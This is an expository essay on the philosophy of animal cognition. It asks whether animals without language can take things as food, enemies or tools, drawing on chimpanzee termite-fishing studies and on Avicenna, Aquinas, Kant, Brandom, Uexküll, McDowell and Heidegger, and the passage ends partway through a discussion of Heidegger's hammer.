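# Can animals without language understand? Sorting things by need and taking them as tools or instructions

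## What is the difference between treating a thing as food and taking it as a tool?

One of the oldest questions in the study of animal cognition, shared with philosophy, is whether a creature without language can understand anything. Animals clearly sort the things around them. A hungry dog treats meat as food, and a sheep treats a wolf as a danger and runs. The dispute is over whether some animals can also take a thing as a tool for a job or as an instruction, without having words for either.

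Food meets a need directly. A dog that eats meat is less hungry. A tool usually meets no need itself but helps the animal get something else that does, so an animal with a tool has to deal with two things and the relation between them. Chimpanzees, for example, fish for termites by pushing a thin stem into a nest, waiting for the insects to bite it, then pulling it out and eating them. The chimpanzee may take the stem to have a role in getting termites, or it may only have learned that pushing stems into nests tends to end in a meal. Much of the argument about animal understanding is about how to tell which of these is happening.

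### One stick, from rot to fishing probe

Iron rusts in wet air and not in dry. This is an example of *differential response*, which means reacting reliably in one way to some things and in another way to others. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, the American philosopher Robert Brandom (2018) points out that in the most general sense of the word, a chunk of iron "classifies" its surroundings by rusting in some of them. He concludes that classifying in this sense cannot be what makes something a thinker, because lifeless things do it everywhere. Classifying in this sense also leaves no room for error, since iron that doesn't rust in wet air hasn't made a mistake.

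Now a termite finds the stick and eats it. The termite responds differentially too, since it chews wood and passes over gravel, but unlike the stick, it has a need. *Classification by need* means sorting things by whether they would satisfy or threaten some need of the animal, and it shows in behavior such as eating, fleeing and mating. Because it has a need, the termite can also go wrong. If it fills its gut with something it cannot digest, it has made a kind of mistake, measured against what termites must do to stay alive. A *norm* is a standard by which an act or use is correct or mistaken, and in this case the norm is biological.

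A stick's category depends on the animal as well as on the stick itself. Pascual-Garrido, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engineering skills in the manufacture of tools by wild chimpanzees* how termite soldiers attack a stem with their mandibles when it enters their nest. The soldiers treat the stem as an intruder, even though a worker outside treated it as food. Termite fishing works only because the soldiers bite the stem.

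An ape uses the stick in yet another way. In *Dexterity and technique in termite fishing by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)*, Osuna‐Mascaró, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) studied video of seven female chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, a forest in the Republic of Congo. A chimpanzee usually arrives at the mound carrying a plant stem. She opens an exit hole with a finger or a twig, slides the stem several inches in, draws it out with termites clinging to it, and eats them off the stem or collects them with her hand. She repeats this in quick cycles. She wants the termites, and the stem matters only as a way to reach them.

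If the ape takes the stem to have that role, she is engaged in *primitive interpretation*. A creature does this when it takes a thing to have a role in getting something done, and shows this in how it chooses, uses or alters the thing, but has no words for the role. Use alone is fairly weak evidence of primitive interpretation, because using the stem could be just the first step in a habit that has often been rewarded.

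Trimming is better evidence that the ape takes the stem as a tool. Before she fishes for termites, the Goualougo chimpanzee pulls the end of the stem repeatedly through her teeth until it frays into a brush, which gives the termites more to bite, according to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, regard the brush as a deliberate improvement rather than wear from use. The chewing yields no food, but it makes the stem better for fishing later. This is easier to explain if the ape already takes the stem as a tool, though a long enough chain of rewarded habits might produce the same behaviour. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger called this sort of preparing, repairing and improving "interpretation", as Mark Okrent recounts in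 *Heidegger’s Pragmatism Redux*, although Heidegger had human beings in mind.

Finally a person picks up the stem and calls it a fishing probe. Brandom's examples suggest that the person has done more than attach a sound to something the ape already had. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things might never make a mistake, but it would not know that a red thing is coloured or that it cannot be green all over. In Brandom's terms, the parrot labels things but does not describe them. He also imagines a man clearing an attic full of boxes marked with red, yellow or green stickers. The man knows only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common, until he learns that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means look again.

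Calling a stem a "fishing probe" is informative in the same way, because the name implies other facts about the stem. It should fit a termite hole, and it won't be useful for cracking nuts. The speaker can draw these conclusions even about a stem in another country, and other speakers can correct her. Primatologists reserve "fishing probe" for the pliable stem and call the stout stick that opens an underground nest a "puncturing stick". Someone who swaps the names breaks a community's norm, even if the swap has no effect on how many termites are caught.

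### Two uses of "concept"

Whether the ape has a *concept* of a probe depends partly on how strictly "concept" is defined. A concept is a general way of thinking of things, but some writers say any creature that can sort things has concepts, while others require the ability to judge or draw inferences. Okrent traces the stricter definition to Immanuel Kant, who treated a concept as a rule for deciding what belongs to a kind.

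Okrent's test case is his two-year-old granddaughter, who puts round blocks in round holes and square blocks in square holes, whatever their colour. She is unsure of the names of the shapes and cannot say what makes a block right for its hole. She therefore has no concept of roundness in the demanding sense of "concept", but she has something like one in the looser sense, which Okrent mostly adopts. A machine might also sort by shape, but Okrent replies that the child sorts for an end of her own, which is to get the blocks through the slots.

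Whether the ape has a concept of a probe also depends on what "concept" means. She may have one if reliably selecting and using probes is enough, but not if she must also know what follows from something being a probe. Two people can therefore agree on everything she does at the mound and disagree about whether she has the concept.

### Why "as" matters

Suppose someone reaches for a glass of wine without knowing that it contains poison. She wants the drink but not the poison, although the drink is the poison. Okrent uses a case like this to show how wanting differs from ordinary physical relations. If the drink is heavier than the spoon, then so is the poison, whatever anyone believes about the glass. But it doesn't follow from her wanting the drink that she wants the poison, because she wants the liquid only as a drink.

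Philosophers say a creature's dealings have an *as-structure* when it deals with a thing as this or that, such as a hammer or food, rather than simply dealing with it. Many of them treat this as the mark of *intentionality*, a technical term that has little to do with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. A slightly wider definition suits the debate about animals better because it doesn't assume that mental pictures or sentences must be involved. On this definition, intentionality is the directedness of a mental state or act at something, which it can get right or wrong. Philosophers disagree over whether acting skillfully for an end is enough for intentionality, or whether a creature must first be able to judge.

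People's words usually show what they take a thing as. The drinker asks for wine and would be horrified to hear the other description. An ape can't tell us, so we have to look at which changes in a thing alter what the ape does with it. If an ape fishes for termites as readily with a brown stem as with a green one but drops any stem that has gone stiff, then colour plays no part in what she takes the stem as, and flexibility probably does. But if every hole she meets has termites in it, this method may never show whether she takes the stem as a thing for getting termites or only as a thing that goes in holes.

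### Three senses of "understand"

People who disagree about whether chimpanzees understand their tools sometimes mean different things by "understand". The most modest sense is *practical understanding*, which is knowing how to deal with things to reach a goal without being able to state the principles involved. This is still a real achievement, and chimpanzees that fish for termites clearly have it.

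In a more demanding sense, taking a thing as a tool means grasping why it works. This *causal understanding* is knowing which features of the thing affect the result, as opposed to remembering what was followed by reward. The two can be hard to tell apart from behavior, as chimpanzees' choice of stems for probing termite mounds shows. At Gombe in Tanzania, Pascual-Garrido and colleagues ran bending tests on 544 samples of plant material collected around termite mounds. Probes from species that the chimpanzees use were 51% less rigid than probes from species they never use. Termite tunnels twist, so a flexible probe should follow the bends where a stiff one would catch. But an ape could learn to pick the right plants by trial and error, or by growing up beside a mother who used them, without understanding that flexibility matters.

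Within the species that chimpanzees use, plants scarred by their harvesting gave more flexible probes than unscarred plants. This makes sticking to familiar species a less complete explanation of their choices, since they also seem to respond to differences between plants of the same species. They might still have learned how a good stem feels in the hand or between the teeth without knowing anything about tunnels. Pascual-Garrido and colleagues leave open how the chimpanzees come to choose so well.

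A third ability is explaining in words, as when a person says that a probe must bend because the termites' tunnels bend. In humans, this ability often accompanies coping and causal understanding, which may be why we use the word "understanding" for all three. But it can exist without practical skill, since someone who has read about flexible probes can explain them correctly and still catch no termites. People disagree about whether coping or causal understanding can exist without speech, and a definition that makes speech part of all understanding decides the question before anyone has studied apes.

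### Three questions to put to any case

*Can one object play different roles for the same animal?* If an animal only ever does one thing with a kind of object, a fixed link between object and response may be enough to explain its behaviour. In about 25 hours of film from termite nests at Goualougo, Musgrave and colleagues found three occasions on which a chimpanzee turned its fishing probe round and used the plain end to clear an exit hole, a job for which chimpanzees otherwise use a finger or a twig. Three occasions are not many, and each animal might have learned the reversal as a separate routine, but the same ape did use one stem for two jobs. Among the termites, the worker that eats a stick and the soldier that bites one are different insects, each with its own response.

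A dog that has eaten its fill may lose interest in meat, whereas a tool would be worth having even before it is used. Of the 239 fishing probes in the same film whose origin observers could establish, chimpanzees had brought 190 with them to the nest. This suggests foresight, but the apes may already have been hungry for termites, and the cameras' narrow view often hid whether an ape had seen the nest before picking the stem. Musgrave and colleagues therefore treat these cases as, at minimum, planning for a current need. They also mention that Goualougo chimpanzees keep their termite tools by them during rests, which comes closer to showing that a tool still matters to an ape when no need is pressing. Critics of such findings reply that an ape may keep an object simply because it associates the object with past rewards. Squirrels also bury nuts for later, so interest that outlasts hunger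 does not by itself distinguish a tool from food.

*Can the animal notice when a thing fails in its role, and fix it?* Chimpanzees at Goualougo often straighten the brush fibres on their probes between insertions, and they repair or discard damaged probes, as Osuna‐Mascaró and colleagues report. *Chimpanzees create and modify probe tools functionally* reports that captive chimpanzees chose an intact tool over a broken one in some experiments. Repairing a tool is more informative than discarding it. An ape might drop a bent stem only because it no longer prompts her to fish, but if she works on it until it will go in again, she behaves as though there were a way the stem ought to be. Decay, too, is a defect only when a stem has a use, and experienced termite fishers rarely pick up old herb stems, which degrade quickly.

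Writers disagree on which of these abilities understanding requires, and some require more than any of them. Okrent says that Brandom, Donald Davidson and Wilfrid Sellars all hold that a creature can take something as something only if it can recognise its own mistakes as mistakes, which they think requires language. Mending a brush tip isn't enough, since an ape could see that something was wrong with the stem without thinking that she had made an error. The philosopher Alva Noë requires far less, and counts a bacterium moving towards sugar as a simple agent with needs and a world. Okrent agrees with him that the beginnings of taking something as something are present in any organism that acts on its surroundings to stay alive. By that standard, the termite eating the stick already takes it as something, though even the ape with her carefully frayed probe doesn't meet Brandom's standard.

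## What does an animal do when it treats something as food or as an enemy?

The best-known early account of classification by need comes from Ibn Sīnā (Avicenna), an eleventh-century Persian philosopher and physician. His example, which al-Fārābī had used before him, was a sheep that sees a wolf and runs away. The sheep can see the wolf's colour and shape, hear its howl and detect its smell, but hostility is not something it can see, hear or smell. Avicenna concluded that the sheep must have another power by which it perceives the wolf as an enemy. His Latin translators called this the *estimative power*, an animal's ability to perceive what a thing means for its own welfare.

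### The wolf's colour and the wolf's hostility

Avicenna counted the estimative power among several inner senses, which he describes in his encyclopedia *The Healing*. Kenny translates and annotates part of it in *Ibn-Sīnā and Thomas Aquinas on the Inner Senses*. One inner sense combines what the outer senses supply, so that an animal can connect the look of a thing with its taste, and the imagination stores the resulting images. The estimative power perceives what Kenny calls "significances", such as hostility, and memory stores those. Avicenna put the store of images at the front of the brain and the store of significances at the back, and held that injuries to the two places damage different abilities. The anatomy is obsolete, but the distinction still matters because an animal could remember exactly what a wolf looks like without knowing that wolves are dangerous.

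Kenny points out that the sheep perceives the wolf *as* harmful without perceiving *that* the wolf is harmful. To perceive that it is harmful, the sheep would have to join the general ideas of wolves and harm in a judgement. Avicenna reserved such judgements for the intellect, which he thought animals lack. The sheep's perception concerns only the wolf in front of it, but the sheep still perceives that wolf as something, and this kind of perception can be wrong. Avicenna's example of a mistake involves people, who may see something yellow and take it for honey, and so for something sweet, before tasting it.

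The theologian Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī, born in the twelfth century, objected that the extra power is unnecessary. If the sheep perceives hostility apart from the look of any particular wolf, it is perceiving something universal, which requires intellect. If it perceives the hostility in the look of this wolf, sight is enough. Avicenna could accept that the hostility belongs to this wolf and still deny that sight is enough, because what the look means to an animal also depends on the animal's needs, which eyesight doesn't supply. A wolf cub, whose needs differ from the sheep's, sees the same grey coat and runs towards it.

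The cub is also a problem for many of Avicenna's Latin readers. According to *Estimative Power as a Social Sense* (Toivanen, 2020), they tended to treat hostility and friendliness as properties in the object, which act on the estimative power much as colours act on the eye. The English friar Roger Bacon thought that a friendly influence from one sheep soothed the organ of estimation in another. If hostility were in the wolf in the way that greyness is, the cub should run too. Hostility is easier to understand as a relation between the wolf and a particular kind of animal.

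The estimative power was supposed to explain more than fear of wolves. Avicenna's sheep also enjoys the company of its flock and looks after its lamb. Toivanen quotes John Blund, an English philosopher of the early thirteenth century, who wrote that the ewe perceives the lamb as something to care for, and the lamb approaches the ewe as something useful to it. So "need" has to be taken broadly. The ewe sorts lambs from other things as reliably as she sorts grass from stones, even though feeding a lamb does nothing for her own hunger.

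Avicenna thought that some of this sorting was learned. Babies suck without being taught, but a dog learns to fear a raised stick after being beaten with one. Perler, in *Why is the Sheep afraid of the Wolf*, asks whether a sheep could go further and conclude that the shepherd has tamed a wolf, which now means to protect the flock. A sheep might well lose its fear of the tame wolf after many harmless meetings, by the same sort of association that made the dog fear the stick, without needing to know why this wolf was safe. But a sheep that had only got used to the tame wolf might be just as relaxed around a wild one.

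### Straw for a nest

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted the idea of an estimative power but limited what an animal can grasp with it. In his *Commentary on Aristotle's De Anima* (translated 1951), he compares a person looking at a tree with a sheep looking at its lamb. The person is aware of the tree as this tree, an individual of a certain kind. The sheep knows the lamb "simply as something to be suckled", and it knows the grass only as its food. In general, Aquinas holds that an animal apprehends a thing by instinct only as the source or target of something the animal does or undergoes. He accepts that the sheep therefore cannot apprehend by this power anything that has no bearing on what it does or undergoes. It can presumably see the colour and shape of a church tower, for example, but its estimative power does not register the tower.

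This claim is puzzling because a ewe doesn't treat all lambs alike. Just before this passage, Aquinas writes that a sheep recognises its own offspring by sight or sound. Jalsevac (2024), in *The Intentio of Pastness in Aquinas's Theory of Memory*, takes such passages to show the influence of Averroes, the twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher. Averroes held that an inner power grasps an object as the individual it is, which lies within its visible and audible features like the kernel of a fruit inside the rind. Toivanen, however, says that Aquinas's sheep may not grasp the lamb as an individual at all. The ewe clearly keeps track of one particular lamb somehow, but Aquinas denies that she thinks of it as a lamb, one of a kind that includes the others in the field.

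His other famous example fits the rule less well. In *The Summa Theologica* (translated 1947), Aquinas argues that animals must perceive more than what pleases or hurts their senses, since they also pursue things for their uses. A sheep runs from a wolf because the wolf is its natural enemy, whatever its colour or shape. A bird gathers straws, which give its senses no pleasure, because they are useful for building its nest. The sheep example came from Avicenna, but Aquinas added the bird himself, as Jalsevac notes.

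Grass satisfies the sheep's hunger, but straw meets none of the bird's needs until the bird has built it into a nest. If the bird really perceives the straw as useful for a nest, then it is already engaged in primitive interpretation, and Aquinas has grouped tools with enemies without noting the difference.

Aquinas says that other animals perceive uses and dangers only by natural instinct, while human beings discover them by comparing one thing with another. According to the encyclopedia article *Estimative Power*, his evidence for instinct is that animals of one species all act in the same way. If every swallow builds the same nest, no swallow has had to work out how to build it. The usefulness of the straw would then explain why swallows have the instinct, even though swallows wouldn't perceive that usefulness. A bird with an urge to pick up straw, followed by an urge to weave it, would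 end up with a nest even if each step was as direct for it as eating is for a sheep.

Still, the fact that all swallows build alike is weak evidence about what a swallow takes straw to be. It suggests that the skill is inherited, but a bird could inherit the ability to choose material by how well it suits a half-built nest. Interfering with the work would give better evidence. Suppose a bird has finished the stiff outer frame and begun to collect soft lining, and someone pulls out part of the frame. A bird that follows a fixed sequence of urges will keep bringing lining. One that goes back for stiff straw behaves as though it were collecting what the nest lacks. Aquinas's argument doesn't depend on any such observation, so his example leaves both possibilities open.

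### Kant's dog and the stable door

At the end of *The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures* (1762), Immanuel Kant considers a dog that distinguishes a roast from a loaf because they give it different sensations, which arouse different desires. He calls this *physical* differentiation, which he defines as being driven to different actions by different representations. *Logical* differentiation is recognising that one thing is not another. It always takes the form of a negative judgement, and the dog does not judge that the roast isn't a loaf.

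Kant was arguing against Georg Friedrich Meier, a German philosopher who credited animals with simple concepts. Browning collects some of Meier's evidence in *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*. Meier's dog wagged its tail with pleasure when he looked at it, so he reasoned that it must be able to tell his face from the rest of him. A cow would stare in astonishment at a new door on her stall. Another cow watched someone open the door to the feed, then tried to lift the bolt with her horn. She became so good at it that people had to lock the door another way. Meier inferred that she could distinguish the bolt, the door and the feed, and that she understood how one led to the next, but he did not think she had any abstract concept of a door.

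Kant replied that an ox may have a clear image of its stable, including the door, without recognising the door as a feature by which one can know the stable. According to Kant, only a creature that can judge "this door belongs to this stable" has a distinct concept of the stable, and he thought no animal could make such a judgment. Browning shows that Kant was drawing on Hermann Samuel Reimarus, who explained the skilled behaviour of animals by drives that the Creator had implanted in them. Reimarus compared these drives to the way a person ducks at a nearby gunshot before having time to think.

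This is a good reply to anyone who infers that an animal has a concept just because it can tell things apart, but it is less convincing about the cow with the bolt. Cows are surely not born with a drive to lift bolts, and this one improved with practice. Kant did accept that animals have an imagination that links one experience with another, so he could say that the cow had come to associate the sight of the bolt with feed. But that explanation depends on what this cow had learned, so Reimarus's comparison with ducking no longer helps much.

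Scholars also disagree about how much awareness Kant left to the ox. Browning distinguishes three readings:

- Animals are clearly aware of particular things, and lack only concepts, judgement and reflection. Sacha Golob, who reads Kant this way, describes a gazelle that sees several lions around it and can keep track of the one that is moving closer.
- Animals have only a confused awareness. Hein van den Berg imagines a dog faced with two people and two cats. It receives four jumbled bundles of impressions, and sorts them by a vague sense of which bundles are alike.
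- Animals are not conscious of anything. Patrick Leland defends this reading, and so does Browning, who argues that in 1762 Kant took consciousness to depend on the ability to judge.

Browning's case rests partly on lecture notes that Kant's student Johann Gottfried Herder took at about the same time. They record the suggestion that animals may distinguish things without being conscious of it, as people do when deep in thought. Someone absorbed in a problem can walk round a puddle and not know afterwards that it was there.

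In *Animals and Objectivity*, Colin McLear argues that animals are aware of objects. He cites the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook based on Kant's lectures, which says that animals are "acquainted with objects" but do not cognize them. McLear considers the worry that this acquaintance might be only a stream of sensations. The French philosopher Condillac imagined a statue whose only sense was smell, and it is hard to see why anything it smelled would seem to it to come from an outside world. McLear replies that there are several grades of objectivity. In one sense, a state is objective if it can be correct or incorrect and merely being in it doesn't make it correct. An animal could have such states without the concept of an object, which Kant thought cognition required.

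The handbook doesn't settle the dispute about consciousness. It places being acquainted with something "with consciousness" one step above what animals can reach, so someone who thinks animals are unconscious can cite it too. McLear's point about correctness matters more for classification by need, and it reveals a gap in Kant's account of the dog. If the roast and the loaf only cause the dog to act differently, Kant has not yet explained how the dog could make a mistake when rusting iron cannot.

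### Hunger, eating and food

Robert Brandom tries to explain such mistakes in *The structure of desire and recognition* (2007), where he reconstructs an argument of the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel remarked that hungry animals don't hesitate over the things around them but simply eat them up. Brandom finds three elements in this. Hunger is a desire, which drives the animal to eat some of the things it meets. Eating is an activity, and to eat something is to treat it as food. Food is a significance that things can have for any animal capable of hunger.

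Rusting has only two elements, the wet air and the iron's response to it, so whether something belongs among the things in which iron rusts depends only on what the iron does. There is no state of the iron that rusting would satisfy. A hungry animal, by contrast, sorts things into those that would satisfy its hunger if it ate them and those that would not. Whether something is food for an animal therefore does not depend only on whether the animal eats it. For example, an apple that no animal finds is still food for deer, because it would satisfy a deer that ate it.

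Suppose a hungry dog eats a sausage made of wax and is still hungry afterwards. Brandom says that an animal takes as food anything it responds to by eating, but that only the things that relieve its hunger really are food. The sausage is therefore food for the dog but not food in itself. If the dog leaves wax alone in future, its eating becomes a more reliable guide to what is food, by a standard that comes from its own hunger. Brandom regards this as the organic basis of experience in the fuller human sense, in which a person finds that two of her commitments conflict and has to give one up.

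Relief from hunger, however, is an imperfect test of whether an animal was right to treat something as food. An animal might fill its stomach with something indigestible and stop feeling hungry while it starved, and poisoned meat relieves hunger before it kills. Both cases count as mistakes under a biological norm like the termite's, but not under Brandom's test, taken strictly. Brandom does explain desires by what they contribute to nutrition, reproduction and the avoidance of predators, which brings the two standards close together, but the same meal can still be a mistake under one and not the other.

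The disappointed bite is also a better model for mistakes about food than for mistakes about enemies. A dog that eats wax finds out that something has gone wrong. A sheep that runs from a harmless sheepdog gets away safely, just as it would have from a wolf, and by running it loses the chance to discover there was no danger. Its mistake is as real as the wax-eating dog's, since sheepdogs don't eat sheep, but its own experience may never correct it unless a shepherd keeps it penned beside the sheepdog for long enough.

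Brandom has a second argument that desire directs an animal at things, which he takes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. A laboratory rat has learned that when a certain note sounds, it can sometimes get food. In every training trial it walks to a bar and pushes it down with a paw. The bar is always three steps away, so in every trial the rat also takes three steps forward and moves its paw down. We can't tell from the training which of these the rat has learned to do. Brandom is confident that if the rat is six steps from the bar when the note sounds, it will walk all the way to the bar and press it rather than stop after three steps and paw at the air. He likewise expects a bird whose nest has been moved a few feet along the branch to sit in the nest rather than where it used to be.

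As with the drinker and the poisoned wine, two descriptions fit everything that has happened so far, and the animal's behaviour turns out to follow one of them. Brandom attributes a "primitive intentionality" to the animal because its desire and its expectations of what acting will bring direct it at a particular object, and the action may fail to satisfy the desire. He calls it primitive because the animal makes no judgements and takes on no commitments, which he thinks a creature can do only among others who hold it to them.

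Brandom confidently predicts how the rat and the bird would behave, but he reports no experiment. Someone who dislikes talk of expectations might say that the sight of the bar has become a cue for walking up to it and pressing. On that explanation, the behaviour is still directed at the bar, as Brandom holds, but the rat need not take the bar to have a role in getting food. Brandom's rat also raises the same difficulty as Aquinas's bird. Both examples are meant to illustrate how needs give things significance, yet neither the rat's bar nor the bird's straw meets a need by itself. The rat is a plain case of classification by need only if the bar, after being paired so often with food, has come to attract it in much the way that food does.

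### The tick's environment

Jakob von Uexküll, a Baltic German biologist, described the simplest case of an animal that lives among things significant to it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he describes a female tick that has climbed to the end of a twig and is waiting for a mammal to pass. She is blind, but her skin senses light, which guides her up. When she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off, she drops. If she lands on hair, she crawls until she reaches a warm, bare patch of skin, then bores in and sucks blood. Uexküll reported that ticks at an institute in Rostock had survived eighteen years without a meal.

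The tick responds to a smell, the touch of hair, warmth and very little else in the forest. Uexküll called the set of things that matter to an animal in this way its *Umwelt*, or surrounding world. The tick can also make mistakes. She has no sense of taste and will suck up any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane. If she drops and lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and must climb back up. But Uexküll does not suggest that she learns from a fall, the way the dog may learn to avoid wax after one bad sausage. The tick will let go again the next time she smells butyric acid.

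The South African philosopher John McDowell generalises from animals' dependence on their needs. In *Mind and World* (1994) he borrows from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer a contrast between living in an environment and having a world. An animal lives in an environment, where its biological needs set it a series of problems and opportunities. Human beings have needs too, but they also have a world, which means that they can step back from their needs and consider how things are, whether or not it affects what they want at the moment. McDowell thinks people acquire a world as they grow up learning a language and how to respond to reasons. Heidegger had drawn a similar line when he called the animal "poor in world". McDowell still grants that animals perceive their surroundings and feel pain and fear, and he does not regard them as machines.

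Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), objected that contrasts of this kind leave out how much some animals learn and explore, and dolphins were his main example. The tick, which makes McDowell's picture look obviously right, is a poor guide to animals in general. Avicenna's dog learned that sticks are dangerous, and Meier's cow learned that lifting a bolt would get her to the feed. No biological need specifies either fact, and another dog with a kinder master might have learned to see a stick as something to chase.

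McDowell can accept all of this. Learning may greatly change which things matter to an animal, but they still matter only because of what the animal needs. The dog fears the stick because it hurts, and the cow lifts the bolt because she wants the feed. An animal that took an interest in something with no bearing on its needs would be stronger evidence against him, and Aquinas's rule also excludes such an interest. Meier's other cow, the one that stared at her new stall door, may not be such an animal, even though the door was neither food nor an enemy. A strange object in the place where she sleeps could be dangerous, and she may have been staring to find out whether to run.

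## What does taking something as a tool add?

A bird can't eat straw and a rat can't eat a metal bar, so if either thing matters to the animal, it matters because of what it leads to. Martin Heidegger gave the best-known account of how things can matter in this way, mostly in *Being and Time* (1927). He was writing about people, so his standard example is a carpenter's hammer, and he soon denied that animals take anything as anything. But speech enters his account only at the last stage, so the account allows for a creature that reaches the earlier stages without ever talking.

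### From hammering to "this is a hammer"

Heidegger begins with *understanding*, by which he means competence. *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux* explains that he had in mind the everyday use of the word for "being able to manage something". A carpenter shows she understands a hammer by hammering well with it. She doesn't have to think about the hammer, and if the work is going well she probably won't. But she does have to see things in terms of the work, for example by noticing that a nail is going in crooked.

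Understanding a hammer as a hammer requires understanding other things too. A hammer is for driving nails, nails hold boards together, and the boards shelter people. Someone who had never encountered nails or boards might enjoy hitting things with a hammer, but she wouldn't understand it as a hammer. Okrent adds the example of a classroom, where the chalk is for writing on the blackboard, the chairs face the blackboard so that students can read it, and everything serves teaching and learning. Heidegger thought that such chains of purposes always end in a way of living, such as being a teacher, and he called the whole arrangement of tools and purposes a *world*.

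A chimpanzee's fishing probe also depends on other things, though fewer of them. It is useless without a hole and termites, and at an underground nest the ape must first open the nest with a stouter stick. If Heidegger is right about hammers, an ape who understood the probe would have to know how to deal with all of these together.

*Interpretation* develops out of this competence. The carpenter notices that the head of her hammer is loose and wedges it tight, or she finds the hammer too heavy for small nails and fetches a lighter one. She is now dealing with the hammer in light of what it is for. Heidegger counted preparing, repairing and improving things as interpretation, and held that such work makes a thing's role explicit. The carpenter can make the hammer's role explicit just by wedging the head, alone and in silence. If she did say something, her sentence would only express how she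 already took the hammer.

Okrent reads Heidegger as saying that ordinary hammering already has an as-structure, which repair makes explicit. But as with the ape's stem, an onlooker learns more from seeing repair than from seeing use, because hammering could be just a habit.

Heidegger turns to *assertion*, such as the sentence "This is a hammer", only after this. He regards it as a derived form of interpretation, because a speaker must already be dealing with the hammer as something before she can tell anyone what it is. A carpenter who finds a hammer too heavy finds it wrong for the job. Assertion also lets people describe the hammer simply as an object of a certain weight, whether or not anybody wants to drive a nail.

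Kant argued that an ox does not recognise the door as a feature of its stable, because it cannot judge that the door belongs to the stable. If Heidegger is right that taking something as something comes before making assertions about it, Kant's argument shows only that the ox can't make assertions. The ox might still take the door as something, and show this in what it does with the door.

### The lizard on the rock and the bee at the bowl

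Heidegger's *Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*, a lecture course of 1929–30, calls the stone "worldless", the animal "poor in world" and man "world-forming". A stone lying on a path presses on the ground, but nothing around it is there for it. A lizard basking on a warm rock has sought the rock out, and if someone moves the lizard away, it starts looking for the rock again. Yet Heidegger doubted that the lizard could experience the rock as a rock. He suggested crossing out the word "rock" when we write that the lizard is lying on a rock, because the lizard has something there but doesn't know it as a rock. Similarly, a blade of grass is only a "beetle-path" to the beetle climbing it, although a farmer can see it as hay for his cow.

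Heidegger crossed out the word because the lizard cannot inquire into what minerals the rock contains, or ask astrophysical questions about the sun. This is a surprising reason, since a carpenter doesn't need to know any metallurgy to take a hammer as a hammer, and a sunbather on the lizard's rock may never wonder what it is made of. Heidegger could reply that the sunbather is at least able to ask. But then the lizard is failing a test of theoretical inquiry, which on his own account comes after practical understanding and interpretation.

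He relied more heavily on an experiment with bees. A bee given more honey than it can hold will drink for a while and then fly off, leaving the rest. But when experimenters carefully cut away a bee's abdomen while it was drinking, it went on drinking as the honey ran out behind it. Heidegger concluded that the bee had never recognised the honey as present, let alone noticed that there was too much. In an intact bee, the feeling of fullness stops the sucking, and a different drive sends the bee back to the hive. He called this condition *captivation*. A captivated animal is so absorbed in whatever its drives are directed at that it cannot stand back from it, and Heidegger thought that all animal behaviour was like this.

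The experiment is good evidence that bees normally stop drinking because they are full, rather than because they estimate how much honey is left. It is much weaker evidence about what a bee takes honey to be. A person who lost the feeling of fullness might also keep eating for too long, while still knowing that she was eating soup. Because honey is food, the experiment bears on classification by need and can't show whether any animal takes a thing as a tool.

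Heidegger told his students that he had chosen bees because the behaviour of higher animals seems to correspond closely to ours, and he wanted a case further from us. That is a sensible precaution against reading human thoughts into animals, but he then based a claim about all animals on one he had picked for being unlike the higher animals, which are the difficult cases. Elden (2006), in *Heidegger's animals*, cites the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's remark that Heidegger's view of animal life is closely tied to the biology of his day, which treated it as a series of blind, instinctive reactions. Schatzki thought that this description no longer seems to fit dogs and baboons.

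Even the bees in the lectures respond to some extent when they don't find their hive. If someone moves the hive back a few metres, they return to the empty spot and then search until they find it. A bee that has spent several hours in a dark box flies off at the wrong angle because the sun has moved, but it stops after roughly the right distance and looks around. The search could be a second routine that starts when the first one ends without a hive, but even then the bee is doing more than repeating the first routine regardless of the result.

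The French philosopher Jacques Derrida also objected to the word "poor", arguing that "poverty" implies a ranking whether one wants it to or not. Heidegger had insisted that he did not mean it as a ranking. He pointed to the falcon's eyes and the dog's nose, and said that an amoeba is as complete an animal as an elephant. Baer (2015), in *The Sheep of the Shepherd of Being*, defends Heidegger by arguing that the lectures were meant to raise the question of what an animal is, rather than to answer it. The lectures give this reading some support, since Elden quotes Heidegger's remark that the thesis of the animal's poverty "must remain as a problem".

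Heidegger had given a different answer a few years earlier. Bailey (2011), in *The Genesis of Existentials in Animal Life*, collects passages from Heidegger's lectures of 1924–26 in which animals have a world. He said that a snail is already in a world while inside its shell, and does not first enter into a relation with the world by crawling out. In 1926 he said that understanding belongs to animals' way of being, and he explained understanding as knowing your way around something. By 1935, according to Baer, he was saying that animals have neither a world nor an environment. He used the same practical idea of understanding when he granted it to animals as when he wrote about hammers, so his later denial that animals have a world needs some further premise.

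That premise is captivation in the lectures of 1929–30 and usually language elsewhere. Elden traces the denial to Aristotle's description of the human being as the animal that has *logos*, which Heidegger translated as speech instead of reason. In a late lecture course, Heidegger said that apes have organs for grasping but no hands, because only a being that can speak can have a hand. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the carpenter's silent repair comes before any sentence about the hammer. Someone who accepts that view can't rule out interpretation in apes just because they don't talk.

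### A stone for nuts and a hammer for nails

Okrent finds a stronger argument in Heidegger, which depends on the difference between what *can be used* for a job and what *is to be used* for it. On Okrent's reading, Heidegger can allow that an animal that picks up a stone and cracks a nut with it treats the stone as a means to an end. But being able to drive nails is neither enough to make something a hammer nor necessary for it to be one. A stone can drive a nail without being a hammer, and a hammer with a snapped handle is still a hammer, though a broken one, even if it can't drive a nail.

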